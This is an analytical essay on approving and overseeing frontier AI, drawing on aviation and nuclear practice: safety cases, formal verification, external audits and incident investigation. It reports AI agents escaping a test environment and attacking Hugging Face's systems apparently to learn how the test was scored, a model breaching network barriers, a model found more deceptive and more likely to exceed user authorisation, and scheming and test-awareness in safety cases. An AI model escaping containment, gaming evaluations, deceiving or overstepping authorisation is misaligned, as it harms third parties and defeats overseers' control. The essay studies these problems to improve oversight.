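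None of these experiments measured whether a second model would catch an agent's harmful actions. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in one of every 1,000 tasks, and a checking model misses 5% of harmful actions in general. If the two models' errors were independent, a harmful action would get through in one of every 20,000 tasks. If the checker missed half of this agent's harmful actions, the figure would be one in 2,000. The checker would still be worth having, but a developer who multiplied the two general error rates would underestimate how often harmful actions get through by a factor of ten.

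### Could proof restore the guarantee?

Some researchers hope to replace such estimates with mathematical proof. A 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability instead of a certainty.

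The approach suits the insulin system. A world model might include the assumptions that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by between 30 and 70 mg/dL, and that the sensor's error never exceeds 20 mg/dL. The verifier could then try to prove that the pump and its guard never push glucose below a chosen limit for any values in those ranges. If hard exercise made one unit lower the patient's glucose by 90 mg/dL, the proof would still be correct but would not protect the patient.

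The agent's world model would have to cover other companies' software, the people who read its emails and what those people do next. *Guaranteed safe AI* research does not require a model of everything, since a cautious model can assume the worst case where behaviour is unknown. But if the model assumes that a reader might do anything with an email, the verifier may be unable to approve sending one.

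Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they see elsewhere in AI. But they object that it covers only three of their eight steps: describing the surroundings, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system. It leaves out hazard analysis, checking the requirements against the hazards, and the overall argument for safety, which they consider the hardest steps and the most likely to go wrong. They accept that the missing steps may be implicit in the proposal. The 737 MAX illustrates their point, since a proof that MCAS met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

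Progress since 2024 has been uneven. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed guaranteed safety as a research goal but described world models with formal guarantees as hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models as they work. The paper is still mainly a research plan, but it cites early results in which researchers could measure how far a learned model differed from the environment it represented.

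Writing the specification is difficult too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that when language models translate ordinary rules into formal logic, the results usually have correct grammar but often the wrong meaning. For example, a company might want its agent never to send customer data outside the firm. A translation that forbids attaching files from the customer folder has correct grammar, but it still lets the agent paste the data into a message. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) adds that a robot program that meets a correct specification can still act unsafely if the robot misreads its surroundings or an action has an unexpected effect.

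Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the best-known programme in this field, Safeguarded AI. It originally planned to fund a general-purpose method for using advanced AI with such guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had dropped this part because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to "come online soon by default". The programme will therefore not test the method as planned, but the decision does not show that the method failed.

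The programme was revised in May 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and now concentrates on tools and on applications in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the tools should let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified products, such as software, much faster than before. Verifying these products is easier than proving that an agent will behave well. A proof can be very hard to find, but a small, conventional program can check it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

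An agent could, for instance, write the dose guard for an insulin pump and a proof that the guard never allows a dose above the set limits. Engineers could check the proof without trusting the agent or understanding its weights. They would still have to decide whether the limits were right for the patient.

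## Which approval methods carry over to AI developers?

Many methods for checking a product fail on a general-purpose agent because it has no fixed task. Methods for approving a product may carry over better because they also examine the people who build it. A developer can still write down why a model is safe, let outsiders challenge the reasoning, and investigate when it turns out to be wrong. AI developers began by borrowing the safety case.

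### From inability to control

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe three kinds of explanation. A developer can argue that the model cannot do a harmful thing even without safeguards (an inability argument), that it could but the safeguards would stop it (a control argument), or that it could but consistently won't (a trustworthiness argument).

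Their template applies inability, the simplest of these, to cyberattacks. The developer starts with the easiest ways the model could help an attacker, such as helping someone with no technical training find weaknesses in a power company's computers. It then chooses tasks, usually hacking puzzles, to stand in for the real attack, and tests whether the model raises that person to the level of a more skilled attacker. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones. This argument assumes that the puzzles are a good guide to real attacks.

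Nobody can write puzzles for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so there the template relies on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that this part of the template has no argument connecting the evidence to the claim of "no risk". It also criticizes AI safety cases more broadly for relying mostly on tests of a finished model that found nothing bad, whereas aerospace engineers call a system safe because of decisions they made throughout its development.

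An inability argument also stops working when models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level on OpenAI's scale of hacking ability (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). A developer of such a model has to rely on control or trustworthiness, which are harder to demonstrate.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover training the model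 to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. They do not cover use of the finished model.

The guidelines partly answer Feakins and colleagues because they start with training. OpenAI has since extended the idea in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release.

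### The weakest step in DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claims that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
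- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of the argument by six outsiders, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They praised it as unusually explicit, but found that nobody had established that a model would need such stealth. DeepMind had relied mainly on an analogy with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

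The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm without stealth. One was the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Another was a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The Knight Capital example is weak because the loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, while its safety case is about deliberate harm. But CrowdStrike is still a serious problem for the argument, because a scheming model that deliberately wrote such an update would only need its reviewers to miss one fault, as they did at CrowdStrike. The damage would then be done, so the model wouldn't have to stay hidden afterwards. The stealth requirement is therefore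 the weakest step, and testing Gemini's stealth more thoroughly would not fix it.

The evidence for the other premise is also limited. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that DeepMind's test tasks give only "weak confirmation" that the model lacks these abilities in real use. The outside reviewers could not tell what system the case covered, because it applied to "internal deployment", which might mean one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

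### How much confidence can a safety case support?

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, put numbers on a fragment of the cyberattack template. The fragment has seven parts, and its conclusion holds only if all seven do. If the doubts about them are independent, assessors can multiply their confidence in each part. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they need this much confidence in every part:

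0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993, or 99.3%

If they are 90% confident in each part, their confidence in the conclusion is only 0.9⁷, or 48%, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% confidence on questions such as what attackers will do next year. They did find that trying to estimate the figures improved the safety case.

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce doubt. If a developer is 90% confident in each of two arguments, and the arguments fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both rely on tests, and there is a 5% chance that the model recognises the tests and behaves differently in them, at least 5% doubt remains however many test-based arguments the developer adds.

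Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models instead of an expert panel to estimate the probabilities, so that others could reproduce the results. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, especially since different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Who can stop a release?

A public authority must approve a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, and a new reactor before a utility can run it. The authority can keep asking for evidence while the applicant bears the cost of the delay. In the United States, developers can release a general-purpose AI model without a regulator's approval. Most of the outsiders who examine AI developers have access but no power to block a release.

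| Judge | What gives it access | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA or NRC | Law | Yes, by withholding approval |
| Evaluators working inside an AI company | An agreement with the company | No |
| Auditors required by Illinois SB 315 | State law | Not by auditing alone |
| Auditors under the White House accord | A voluntary promise | No |
| The AI company's own leaders | Their jobs | Yes |
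| A court | Its power to order disclosure | Yes, if someone sues and wins |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the closest access to an AI developer so far. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in autumn 2026 to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. The main exception is information likely to leak, including the models' designs, or architectures. This is a serious gap, because a new architecture could make a model's reasoning much harder to monitor. Aviation and nuclear regulators see trade secrets, and the law requires them to keep those confidential. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

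An outside audit required by law, as in Illinois, is more secure than one under an agreement that a company can end. But an auditor produces a report, and someone else has to act on it. The White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

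Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company's own leaders would decide whether a training run goes ahead. Several of them would review each safety case, and any one could veto the run (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). The leaders responsible for the run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. Boeing's employees similarly check designs for the FAA, but the FAA issues the certificate.

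OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised, which shows that the company can refuse its own product. The blogger thezvi welcomed the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But the decision was a fairly easy test of OpenAI's restraint, because the predecessor was less than a month old and the new model would have served users badly.

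Staff can also influence a company's decisions, but the company can dismiss them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had helped write the cyberattack template. The researchers said they had raised concerns about new architectures. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that their concerns played no part in the firings, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. At the time, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings showed the danger of letting AI companies supervise themselves.

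A court could force a company to stop. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its safeguards. But courts act only when someone brings a case, and judges are poorly suited to assessing each new model.

### Planning for abilities nobody asked for

A predetermined change control plan lets a medical device manufacturer get approval in advance for a list of changes. The developer of a general-purpose model can't write such a list. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what these models can do after training them. For example, a developer may retrain a model to write better programs and find that it has also become better at breaking into other people's software.

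The plan could still specify when earlier evidence is no longer valid. One comparison is DO-330, aviation's rules for software tools, which Zietsman applies to the documents that govern AI systems. He calls this an analogy and is promoting his own framework for such documents, but the rules also make sense for the models themselves.

| What has changed | DO-330's rule for a tool | A similar rule for an AI model |
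|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The earlier approval stands | With the same weights, tools and uses, earlier tests still count |
| Only the surroundings | The developer must show that the new surroundings are equivalent | If the model gains access to email, the developer must show that earlier tests covered this |
| The tool itself | An impact analysis determines what to repeat | After retraining, the developer repeats nearly everything |

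The last rule is much harsher for AI, because engineers have no traceability links to guide an impact analysis after retraining. Under DO-330, the approval also lapses unless the developer shows that it still applies.

Since the plan cannot list the changes, it would have to state what must stay the same. It would name the model's permitted uses and tools. It would set minimum scores for honesty and for staying within a user's instructions, which would have caught the decline in GPT-6.1 Astra. It would also set maximum scores for dangerous abilities, and state how long testers must search for unlisted ones and who can stop the release if they find one.

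DeepMind sets alert thresholds low enough that a model below them should not become dangerous before the next regular test. Suppose the dangerous level is 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and no model has ever gained more than 10 points between tests. An alert at 45% is low enough if gains stay that small, but a model that scores 44% and then gains 20 points will pass 60% before anyone tests it again. A testing plan should therefore limit both the time and the amount of training between tests.

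In late 2026 OpenAI suggested a trigger that needs no list of abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set limit. The limit would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

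OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. A model could also gain a dangerous ability while its perplexity stayed the same, so perplexity may be a useful reason to do more tests but should not be the only one.

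Businesses that build on someone else's model have an additional problem, because the developer may update the model without telling them. If a hospital has tested an agent that books appointments, an update could make those tests out of date. The developer would have to announce each update and keep the old version running while the hospital repeated its tests.

### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

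In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published a technical report in August.

On 26 August, METR published what it called a brief independent investigation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

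In some ways this compares well with aviation, where a final accident report often takes a year or more. METR reported about six weeks after the attack, and it could study the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. A flight recorder provides nothing similar for a pilot. (A model's written reasoning may leave out what matters, though, as OpenAI itself warns.)

The main weakness was that METR had to rely on the cooperation of the company it was investigating. American law lets NTSB investigators demand records and question witnesses, and a manufacturer helps with the investigation but cannot decide what the NTSB publishes.

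This matters most for mistakes by management. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that two employees had warned executives about security months earlier. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. METR's report concentrated on the agents' behaviour. An accident investigator would also ask why managers had rejected the warnings, just as the Nimrod inquiry examined the organisations behind the aircraft's safety case.

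Despite the lessons of an escape in July, a model in training got past OpenAI's network barriers on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system will limit the damage only if someone notices the problem soon enough to give the order.

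OpenAI's guidelines should make later investigations easier because they call for tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They also set out how to find the causes of incidents and escalate serious ones. But thezvi could not find a rule that an attempted escape counts as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. Aviation authorities, by contrast, collect reports of near misses because a similar event may end in a crash.

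No authority can make other AI companies act on the lessons of an incident either. When Airbus found a possible weakness in the A320's software, European regulators ordered every affected airline to replace the software before the next flight. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could halt its own training, but nobody could order other developers to check whether their agents could escape in the same way.

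### Is it too early for aviation-style approval?

Critics of such approval can argue that it depends on an agreed engineering theory, which AI lacks. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that current methods lack the theories needed to assure how AI systems behave. An official certificate might therefore give people unjustified confidence in an AI system.

The reply to this objection is that the lack of theory is a reason to restrict what AI may do. Aviation's draft standard for learned software does this by excluding functions above DAL C. A regulator could similarly approve an agent to match invoices but not to manage chemotherapy appointments, and allow more uses as evidence accumulated. This answers the objection well, because whoever wants wider use has to justify it.

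Limits on use would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because it happened during a test. Unlike an unapproved autopilot on a laboratory bench, an AI agent can do damage before anyone decides to release it. Restrictions would therefore have to cover training and testing too.

Approval could also entrench large firms. If each review cost $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on one review, while a start-up with $20 million would spend all of it. A regulator could reduce this problem by basing its demands on what a model can do and where people will use it. A small firm selling an agent that processes invoices would then face a modest review, but it would be hard to justify exempting a small firm whose model could break into hospital computer systems.

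Influence over the rules may be the more worrying advantage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. Aircraft manufacturers also help write aviation's standards, but a public regulator decides whether to accept them.

Delaying releases also does harm. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months. If a developer produced a new model every month and each needed such a review, the public would always be about three models behind. Some of the delayed models would have helped people find and fix security holes before attackers used them. But users would still have the earlier models, so they would miss only the improvements. A regulator could also let a small group of defenders use a new model during the review.

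OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers had comparable standards. A rule that applied to all developers would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among companies in countries that enforced it.
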